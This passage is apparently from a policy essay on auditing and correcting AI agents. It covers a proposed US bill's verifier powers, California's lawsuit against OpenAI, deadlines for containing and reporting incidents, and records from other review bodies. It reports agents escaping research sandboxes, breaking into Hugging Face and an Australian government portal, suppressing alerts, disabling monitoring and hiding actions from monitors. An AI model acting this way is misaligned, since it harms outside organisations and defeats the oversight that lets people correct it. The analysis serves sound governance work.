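This is much stronger than the access OpenAI gave its November assessors, because a developer that withheld necessary records could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. During a compliance audit, the developer could still restrict note-taking or require on-site work. During verification, the developer's security rules would have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on access. Verifiers would need a government licence, and they would send their reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften them first.

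The duty to fix problems is weaker. After a verifier's report, the developer must describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the department receives the verifier's opinion on whether that is adequate. If the developer refuses a change and the verifier calls the refusal inadequate, the department will know, but the bill's penalties don't clearly cover the refusal. They do cover false statements, so a developer might be safer openly refusing a repair than promising one it doesn't intend to make. Future regulations could change this, because the bill directs the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license".

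Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to look hard and should discourage lenient reports. It could also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, which would make it harder for a developer or an official to see which ones matter.

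The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the department does with verifiers' reports. If it rarely acts, states would have given up their own audit rules for a right of access that seldom leads to repairs.

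### Emergency orders and the cost of a mistake

The bill provides direct power to stop a model only in emergencies. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order could be total or limited to certain users and purposes. It would normally also apply to modified versions of the model, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training the model slightly further. It would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer violate it.

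Trahan's office summarises the safeguards. A provisional order can rest on a preliminary judgment but expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

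"Catastrophic" means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The known damage to Hugging Face was far below that threshold. To stop OpenAI's agents, the Secretary would have had to argue that they might soon do something far worse. The bill offers little between a recommendation the developer can refuse and an order reserved for an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps earlier.

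The right amount of evidence for an order depends on what a mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that a suspected fault is real, H the daily harm if it is, and C the daily cost of stopping the agent. If both can be measured in money, stopping makes sense when

qH > C.

Suppose suspending the refund agent costs $2,000 a day, and the auditors suspect that a phrase spreading online makes it pay 200 improper refunds of $350 each day. The possible harm is $70,000 a day, so a 3% probability is enough to justify a suspension. If the fault causes only five such refunds a day, the harm is at most $1,750, so a suspension wouldn't be justified even if the auditors were certain of the fault, and a payment block would be the better remedy. This calculation shows why a short, reversible order can be justified by weaker evidence than a permanent one. It is less useful for irreversible harm or injuries,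 where a company should accept a higher cost to avoid the risk.

Anyone subject to an order needs a way to challenge it. Under the bill, the developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. The order would take effect on delivery and stay in force unless it was set aside, limited or suspended. That seems right for a real emergency, because if an appeal automatically lifted the order, the developer could resume the dangerous activity just by filing one.

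Liability is harder to get right. A reviewer that has to pay for every mistaken warning will warn too rarely, but one that faces no consequences may become careless. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This immunity covers a verifier that misses a catastrophe, but it doesn't obviously cover one that raises a false alarm and costs the developer millions in sales. The protection is therefore weakest when a verifier is deciding whether to issue a warning. Trahan's summary doesn't mention compensation for a developer that successfully challenges an order.

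In the EU, a company can sue the Commission for damages over an unlawful decision, but it has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so the Commission is unlikely to have to pay for a reasonable mistake. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A mandate could apply the same rule to false alarms, protecting reviewers who make an honest mistake but not those who ignore evidence that the alarm was false.

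### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can order a company to change even if no AI law gives a reviewer that power. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance and the company broke California's Unfair Competition Law. Both laws apply to businesses generally. The FRONTIER Act would preserve such laws, so states could probably still bring similar suits if it passed.

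Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'* (2026) adds that the state wants OpenAI to return money obtained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

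The penalty depends on how the court counts violations, and it could be very small. The complaint cites OpenAI's statement that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, each defendant would pay $1.75 million. Counting everyone who received a misleading statement could make the penalty far higher. Unless the court does that or orders OpenAI to give up profits, OpenAI has more reason to worry about the injunction than the penalty.

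An injunction ordering OpenAI to monitor its agents would be better if it required monitoring outside the agents' reach and named someone to test it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Without those requirements, OpenAI could easily comply by using a system that its agents could switch off.

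This route also lets investigators get evidence. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and can seek more documents as the case proceeds. But the state sued four months after the attack, and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The remedy is limited in that an injunction against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors, but OpenAI's objection doesn't answer the allegations.

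### Stopping the refund agent without destroying the evidence

The board's audit committee can give the retailer's auditors the power to order a temporary payment block, so they don't need a statute. The block lapses unless the committee confirms it. The head of customer operations can appeal to the committee, but the block stays on in the meantime. Management knows the business better, so it decides on permanent changes, which must meet the criterion.

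The order of the steps matters, because a hasty shutdown can erase the agent's unfinished work and temporary files.

1. Stop the money. The retailer disables the agent's payment credential but doesn't delete it, since deletion might also remove the history of its use. The agent can still talk to customers and pass their refunds to staff.
2. Save the evidence. The retailer pauses any task in progress and copies the logs, approvals, instructions, settings and customers' messages. It gives the auditors a hash of the copy and stops routine deletion. It also asks the payment processor and the model's developer to keep their records and the exact model version.
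3. Restore payments with a limit. The new credential works only through a gateway that adds up all the payments on an order and requires approval before the total passes $200.
4. Look for the cause. The auditors replay the six bad refunds on the saved version with a dummy payment system. If the new model version caused the fault, the retailer can go back to the old one.
5. Put things right. The retailer searches for similar refunds outside the sample, pays customers who are still owed money and tells anyone whose data the agent exposed.

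It makes sense for the retailer to stop the payments before copying the evidence, because the agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, or about 42 an hour, and disabling its credential shouldn't alter the records of earlier payments. If the agent can change its own logs, the retailer should remove that access at the same time. If the agent is attacking another company's systems, the retailer should cut it off immediately, even though some evidence may be lost.

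OpenAI faced a harder version of this choice after the Hugging Face attack and encrypted its research model instead of deleting it. The retailer can't do the same with a model it rents, so it has to rely on its contract with the developer to keep the old version available.

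## Setting deadlines and checking that the repair worked

A mandate that only told the retailer to "resolve findings within 30 days" would let the agent overpay customers for 29 days and would provide no remedy if somebody deleted the logs on day two. Each step needs its own deadline, with a starting event and a consequence for missing it. These limits would suit the retailer, but a company whose agents can break into other people's systems needs much shorter ones.

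| Step | What starts the clock | Limit | If the retailer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Anyone reports a suspected violation | Same day | The auditors report any lost record as a separate failure |
| Contain the harm | The auditors or staff confirm one violation | 24 hours | The auditors order the payment block themselves |
| Report the incident | Anyone has reason to think a customer or outsider was harmed | 2 days for a first notice, 15 for a full one | The auditors notify the people affected |
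| Grant access | The auditors send a written request | 3 working days | The request counts as granted |
| Reply to findings | The auditors deliver the finding | 10 working days | The finding goes to the audit committee without a reply |
| Repair | The retailer accepts the finding, or the committee upholds it | 30 days | The block stays on, and the head of operations explains the delay to the committee |
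| Publish | The auditors finish their report | 30 days, or longer for flaws that attackers could exploit | The auditors publish without the retailer's comments |

It is better to count a deadline from an event whose date the company can't easily change, such as an alert, an email or a request from the auditors. Companies usually prefer to count from when they have confirmed the problem, but then they can postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

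A single figure for "response time" can hide large differences in how quickly an organization detects, contains and reports an incident. According to OpenAI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cyber evaluation on 25 July in which some agents went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days later, on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI, whose model was involved, on 3 August, six days after detecting the problem.

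### What a day of delay costs

At the 0.5% rate the auditors measured, the agent breaks the limit about five times a day. Assume that each violation costs the retailer $300 more than it should have paid. The loss after t days is

5 × $300 × t = $1,500t,

which is $3,000 after two days and $22,500 after 15. If the full repair takes 30 days and nothing else changes, the loss reaches $45,000. If the retailer blocks the payments on day two, it stays at $3,000 however long the repair takes. Containment therefore deserves the strictest deadline, and once it works, engineers can take the time to repair the agent properly.

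Losses build up at the same rate before anyone knows about the fault. If the auditors check payments once a month, a fault that starts on a random day will go unnoticed for about 15 days on average. This adds another $22,500 in losses before any deadline in the table starts to run. A daily database query would cut that to less than a day's losses.

Losses can accelerate when a trick for getting improper refunds spreads online or when agents share methods with one another. In the Hugging Face attack, agents were running code on the company's servers by the afternoon after one of them found working credentials, so a two-day deadline for containment would have been far too long.

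### Reporting deadlines in current law

Legal deadlines mostly concern reports to the authorities.

| Rule | Deadline | Incidents | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | Unclear until the duties on high-risk systems start, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| | 10 days | A death | |
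| | 15 days | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, for companies that signed it |
| | 15 days | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
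| | 15 days | Other critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | No, it starts in January 2027 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed most of the rules for those. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report under the article until they start.

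The European Commission's *Article 73* contains some good ideas for a private mandate. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and the periods in the table are outer limits. If its investigation is unfinished, it can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, whereas most reporting rules set a deadline only for the company.

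A deployer's knowledge can start the period too. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the duties pass to the deployer if it can't reach the provider, including when the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. This rule makes sense for agents that several companies run together, and the retailer could copy it into its contract with the model's developer.

For most failures of deployed agents, the reporting threshold will matter more than the length of these deadlines. A string of $350 refunds isn't serious harm to property, and the refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so none of the four rules would require the retailer to report them. The Code of Practice covers cyber incidents more directly. But the person whose system an agent broke into may still hear nothing, because reports under the Code go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the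 public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an internal model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, which it was supposed to answer using published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and found a way to run its own instructions on the server without an account or password.

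| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to the email because it uses the US date of the breach, 18 June.

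OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the late notice is more troubling than the hack. This seems right, because OpenAI couldn't have known the data was mostly harmless until it looked, and the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same flaw.

A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the notice forward by 14 days and a five-day limit by 24. Even an email sent on the day of discovery would have arrived 54 days after the breach. About two-thirds of the delay came before discovery, when none of the reporting deadlines applies.

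OpenAI had no deadline for searching its runs for breaches. It found this one in a review of old training and evaluation runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Suppose it had been required to search every run with internet access within 14 days, and to notify any affected outsider within two days of a discovery. If the search had caught the breach, Services Australia would have heard by about 5 July. A search deadline is expensive to meet when a company has billions of runs, but it is the only one of these deadlines that could have avoided most of the delay. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related criticism of the EU AI Act, whose intermittent oversight they consider poorly suited to agents.

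OpenAI has since set itself a much faster target. Its August post on pacing model development describes monitors that examine agents' activity as it happens. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a good rule because it calls for a pause, rather than more investigation, when staff are still unsure.

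A 30-minute deadline can only help with activity that the monitors see. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an outside estimate that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. That estimate describes the system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. For traffic outside the system, the 30 minutes would never have started.

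ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying that it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Four weeks of checking did not make the notice accurate. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a subsequent briefing for the responsible minister repeated this. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's later account, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A first notice within two days, marked as incomplete, would have done less damage than a late one that people took to be complete. The mandate should also require the company to promptly correct anything it has already told the people affected.

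OpenAI also sent the notice to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there began to deal with it. A notice should count as given only when someone at the affected organisation acknowledges it. If nobody replies within a few hours, the sender should telephone. Services Australia then took another four days to confirm the flaw and shut the portal, which is slow for a system that someone had already broken into. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

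Public disclosure needs its own deadline, because both sides of an incident can have reasons to keep quiet. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief planned to seek OpenAI's agreement that neither would publish without the other's consent. OpenAI's new framework for reporting misalignment sets targets of six business days for cases ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which Tom's Hardware reports only an intention to publish a first notice as soon as possible. There is a security reason to wait while a victim fixes a flaw, but this approach leaves the cases with outside victims as the ones without a fixed date. A final date, after which either side may publish, would solve this without forcing anyone to reveal an unfixed flaw on the first day.

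### Testing a repair

After the retailer has changed the agent, the auditors have to find out whether the change worked.

1. **Reproduce the failure.** The auditors replay the six bad refunds on the old version first. If the old version behaves well in the replay, the test has failed to recreate the problem, and a good result from the new version means very little.
2. **Try cases the repair team hasn't seen.** The auditors keep back some cases, and invent others that reach the same outcome by another route. The agent might split a refund into three payments, spread it over two orders or offer store credit instead.
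3. **Watch live use.** The auditors add up every payment on every order in the processor's record, and count the attempts that the block stopped. If those attempts become more common, the block is working but the agent's behaviour is getting worse.
4. **Let someone else close the finding.** The engineer who made the repair knows most about it, but also wants to be finished and will naturally test the failures they had in mind when they designed it.

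Reviewers should test the version in live use. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported a flaw that OpenAI had found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time. Someone who checked only the source code would have thought the error was fixed while other companies were still running the faulty software.

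The less often a failure happened before the repair, the longer it takes to check that the repair worked. If violations arrived independently, once every g days on average, the chance of seeing none in T days if the repair changed nothing is e^(−T/g). This falls to 5% when T is three times g. The refund agent broke its limit about five times a day, so one ordinary day without a violation is strong evidence of a change. A failure that used to happen once a month needs three months without a violation. The retailer should still watch its agent through a busy period, such as the weeks after Christmas, when customers may ask for different things.

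### How many clean runs are enough?

In the July evaluation, AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. With a sample that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. If the agents or the test environment were then repaired, AISI would need 299 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 1%. This is the same calculation the auditors used for missing refunds, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. About 36 clean runs would suggest only that the rate had fallen below 8.2%, which is a much weaker claim.

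The larger test is also hard to pass. If the repair had cut the true rate to 0.5%, which comfortably meets the criterion, the chance of 299 clean runs would be only 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would be about 74%. A reviewer who expects an occasional failure can plan 473 runs, which would still support a rate below 1% if one of them failed. As with the refund sample, the reviewer has to choose the 473-run test in advance.

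These figures apply only if the retest conditions are comparable to the original ones. In July, AISI deliberately gave the agents live internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It named several systems as out of scope but didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed to what happened. If AISI retested with the internet off, 299 clean runs would show very little about how the agents behave when it is on. If it added a clear instruction, which may well be the easiest repair, the runs would test whether the instruction works, but not whether the model had become more careful without one.

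The runs also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong because one agent's misbehaviour can make another's easier. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned events, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. OpenAI reports that in one of these two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other company's agent had left in public view. A reviewer should therefore clear away accounts, files and credentials between runs, and then run a smaller test in which agents can find what earlier agents left behind, because they can in real use.

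### Who closes the finding

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring. The two worked from 21 July to 11 August with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood still hadn't verified OpenAI's patches when they published a summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times.

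Ten weeks had passed since the review ended. Repeating the known attacks on the patched system would presumably take much less time than finding them did, though looking for variants could take longer. A mandate should therefore reserve a few days for a return visit once the company reports that the repair is finished.

The reviewer should have a deadline too, because companies may object that an outsider could hold up a repair by never testing it. The company should install its repair immediately, and the reviewer should then have, say, ten working days to test it. If the reviewer misses that deadline, the finding's status becomes "repaired, not verified", so that the company isn't penalised for the reviewer's delay and readers know that the repair is the company's claim, not a test result.

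### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI twice paused some of its own work in the summer and autumn of 2026, and each time decided when to resume. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work case by case. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

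OpenAI's pause was a serious measure. The company describes expensive engineering work and delays to its research, and estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. But OpenAI said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it went ahead with the largest run, and it didn't publish how much evidence would be enough. Outsiders could see that the pause had ended, but not whether OpenAI had met a standard it had set beforehand.

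On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. The incident happened 33 days after OpenAI described new controls to isolate risky work from the internet.

The incident shows that OpenAI's decision to resume didn't guarantee protection against the kind of failure the August work was meant to prevent. Either the faulty setting dated from before August and the checks missed it, or the repairs introduced it and nobody noticed before a model found it. In both cases, an internal certificate that OpenAI's models couldn't reach the internet would have been wrong.

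This incident doesn't show that the August repairs were useless. They may have closed the routes they were designed to close, and reduced the number of escapes or the time it took to notice one. One incident isn't enough to judge that without knowing the number of comparable runs before and after the repairs. The incident also doesn't show that an outside reviewer would have found the error. Outside reviewers miss things too, and METR and Redwood examined monitoring as it stood by 21 July, so their review didn't test the network controls that came later.

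Before the second restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the settings of OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

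Attacking a repair tests it much better than inspecting it does, and OpenAI deserves credit for describing how often its attacks succeeded, though it gave no figures. But OpenAI had also attacked its environments during the August pause, and there was still a way out in September. This time, it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That finding does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

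OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, so no outsider could have questioned the evidence before work resumed. It would be better if the company wrote down its conditions for restarting when the pause began. Before restarting, it would give a reviewer the test results and five working days to look for a serious gap, and it would publish the reviewer's answer with the announcement. If the reviewer objected, the company could limit the restart to work that didn't depend on the disputed repair.

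Companies may pause less readily if they need an outsider's approval to restart. OpenAI's pauses were voluntary, and an early pause with an imperfect restart is better than no pause. So it seems wise to let a company pause on its own authority at any time and restart low-risk work without waiting for approval. The outside check should apply to the models and tools involved in the incident, where another failed repair would do the most harm.

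## How review bodies with and without these powers have performed

Outsiders have been investigating misbehaving AI agents for only a few months, too short a time to show how often their findings lead to repairs. Review bodies in other fields have longer records. The five in this table have different combinations of information, criteria, remedies and deadlines.

| Body | Information | Criteria | Remedies | Deadlines |
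|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's consumer agency, which enforces the city's law on hiring software | Complaints and the audits that employers publish | A formula for measuring bias, but no pass mark | Fines for a missing audit or notice, but no power under this law to stop the use of a biased tool | A new audit every year, but none for a repair |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Largely what the company hands over | "Unreasonable risk to public safety" | Can suspend or revoke a permit | Suspension can start at once, with no set end |
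| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents | Can compel evidence | The Board judges whether each response is acceptable | Recommendations only | The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days |
| Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms | What Meta agrees to provide | Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments | Binding decisions on single posts, recommendations on policy | Meta replies to recommendations within 60 days |
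| Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms | A legal right to relevant data and premises | The duties in the Act | Recommendations, with a regulator behind them that can impose fines | The platform must act or explain within one month |

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer in New York City that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

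impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and still comply with the law, although other discrimination laws apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers in the first months of New York City's Local Law 144 and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers only hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The students couldn't distinguish an employer that ignored the law from one that had no such tool, which is the situation the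 title describes.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had a good reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* points out that publishing a bad ratio could provide the evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Such a lawsuit can cost far more than the fines for not publishing, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

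The criteria were also loose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) adds that the city's guidance appears to let auditors pool data from different jobs and employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for a warehouse job, and the reverse for an office job. In each job, the less-selected group's selection rate is half the other group's, a ratio of 0.5. In the pooled data, the tool selects 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

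In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

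It is unclear how much of this failure was due to a lack of power. *Null Compliance* reports that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the agency may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. Both could be partly right. The agency needs no special power to read the audits that employers have posted, but it would need the power to demand records to find tools that employers haven't disclosed. The agency also had a written procedure for investigations and access to the city's technology experts but used neither when it judged possible violations, a problem that more power wouldn't have fixed.

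The agency blamed limited resources and disputed that non-compliance was widespread. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, find out why it received so few complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential problems. The Comptroller could only publish these refusals. The Comptroller had also reviewed the city's own use of AI in 2023, and City & State (2026) describes a follow-up that criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

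The law did change how some employers behaved. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found employers that had stopped using AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. That may have protected some applicants from biased software, but nobody knows whether the human decisions that replaced it were fairer.

### California's vehicle regulator and Cruise

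On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV said it could do this immediately and for as long as it thought necessary. Its reasons included the accusation that Cruise had withheld video of a crash and misrepresented the safety of its technology, as Valdes-Dapena reports in *GM self-driving car subsidiary withheld video of a crash, California DMV says*. Cruise replied, in a statement carried by The Robot Report, that it had shared the full video with the DMV and two other regulators shortly after the crash.

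The DMV said that at a meeting on 3 October, Cruise showed it only the footage up to the car's first stop. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably stopped some of them from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. If the law firm is right, Cruise could truthfully say it had played the video even though the DMV never saw the crucial part.

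The DMV took 11 days to act once it had the full video. If it had received a copy on 3 October and taken the same time, it would have suspended the permits ten days earlier. A reviewer should ask for a copy of the raw record on the first day rather than rely on a company's presentation of it. The retailer's auditors would be relying on such a presentation if the support team showed them a transcript on a shared screen without giving them a copy.

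Once the DMV acted, its power worked very well. The agency took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads at once, and *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reports that Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere within days. The fines came much later and were tiny for a company owned by General Motors. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving the federal regulator a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

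The case also shows the risk of splitting powers without coordination. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission had overlapping authority over driverless cars. The city had asked the Commission to set safety requirements before letting the service expand. Cruise got its final permit for commercial service less than three months before the DMV took its cars off the road.

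### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony, but it can't order an airline, a carmaker or a government agency to change anything. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. Companies that receive recommendations have no similar duty to reply.

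This has worked better than one might expect. The NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* counts more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and puts the share closed with an acceptable response at 82%. The Board decides what is acceptable, which makes the figure more credible than one based on the recipients' own claims. But the figure doesn't measure how often recommendations lead to prompt repairs, because closing one usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page. On 30 September 2025, 1,143 recommendations were still open.

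The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives the Board's figures for 2025. "Refused" here means the Board closed the recommendation as unacceptable.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as refused | Acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Rest of the Department of Transportation | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone else | 86 | 6 | 93% |
| Total | 113 | 12 | 90% |

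The Department of Transportation as a whole, which must reply within 90 days, did worse (82%) than everyone else, most of whom have no such deadline. The duty to reply may still be useful, because the Board tends to ask the department for new regulations, which are slow and contentious, and companies for smaller changes, such as a better maintenance schedule. But the figures don't support the idea that a deadline for replying produces repairs by itself.

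The shares also leave out recommendations that an agency has resisted but the Board is still pursuing. At the end of 2025, the Department of Transportation had 186 of these, including 60 at the FAA and 62 at the road safety regulator. In *Up in the Air*, the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism and the broadcaster InvestigateTV examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA. Nearly a quarter had either ended in a refusal or been replaced by the Board with a new recommendation after another crash.

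Recommendations from the NTSB can be acted on quickly or slowly, even after the same accident. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the design of the airspace in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB made 50 more in its final report in January 2026. Six months later, it said that many of the serious safety gaps remained and that Congress had gone into its August recess without passing a final bill. The NTSB had the same evidence and authority throughout, but the March recommendations needed only one official's agreement, while the later ones needed many more people to act.

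### Meta's Oversight Board

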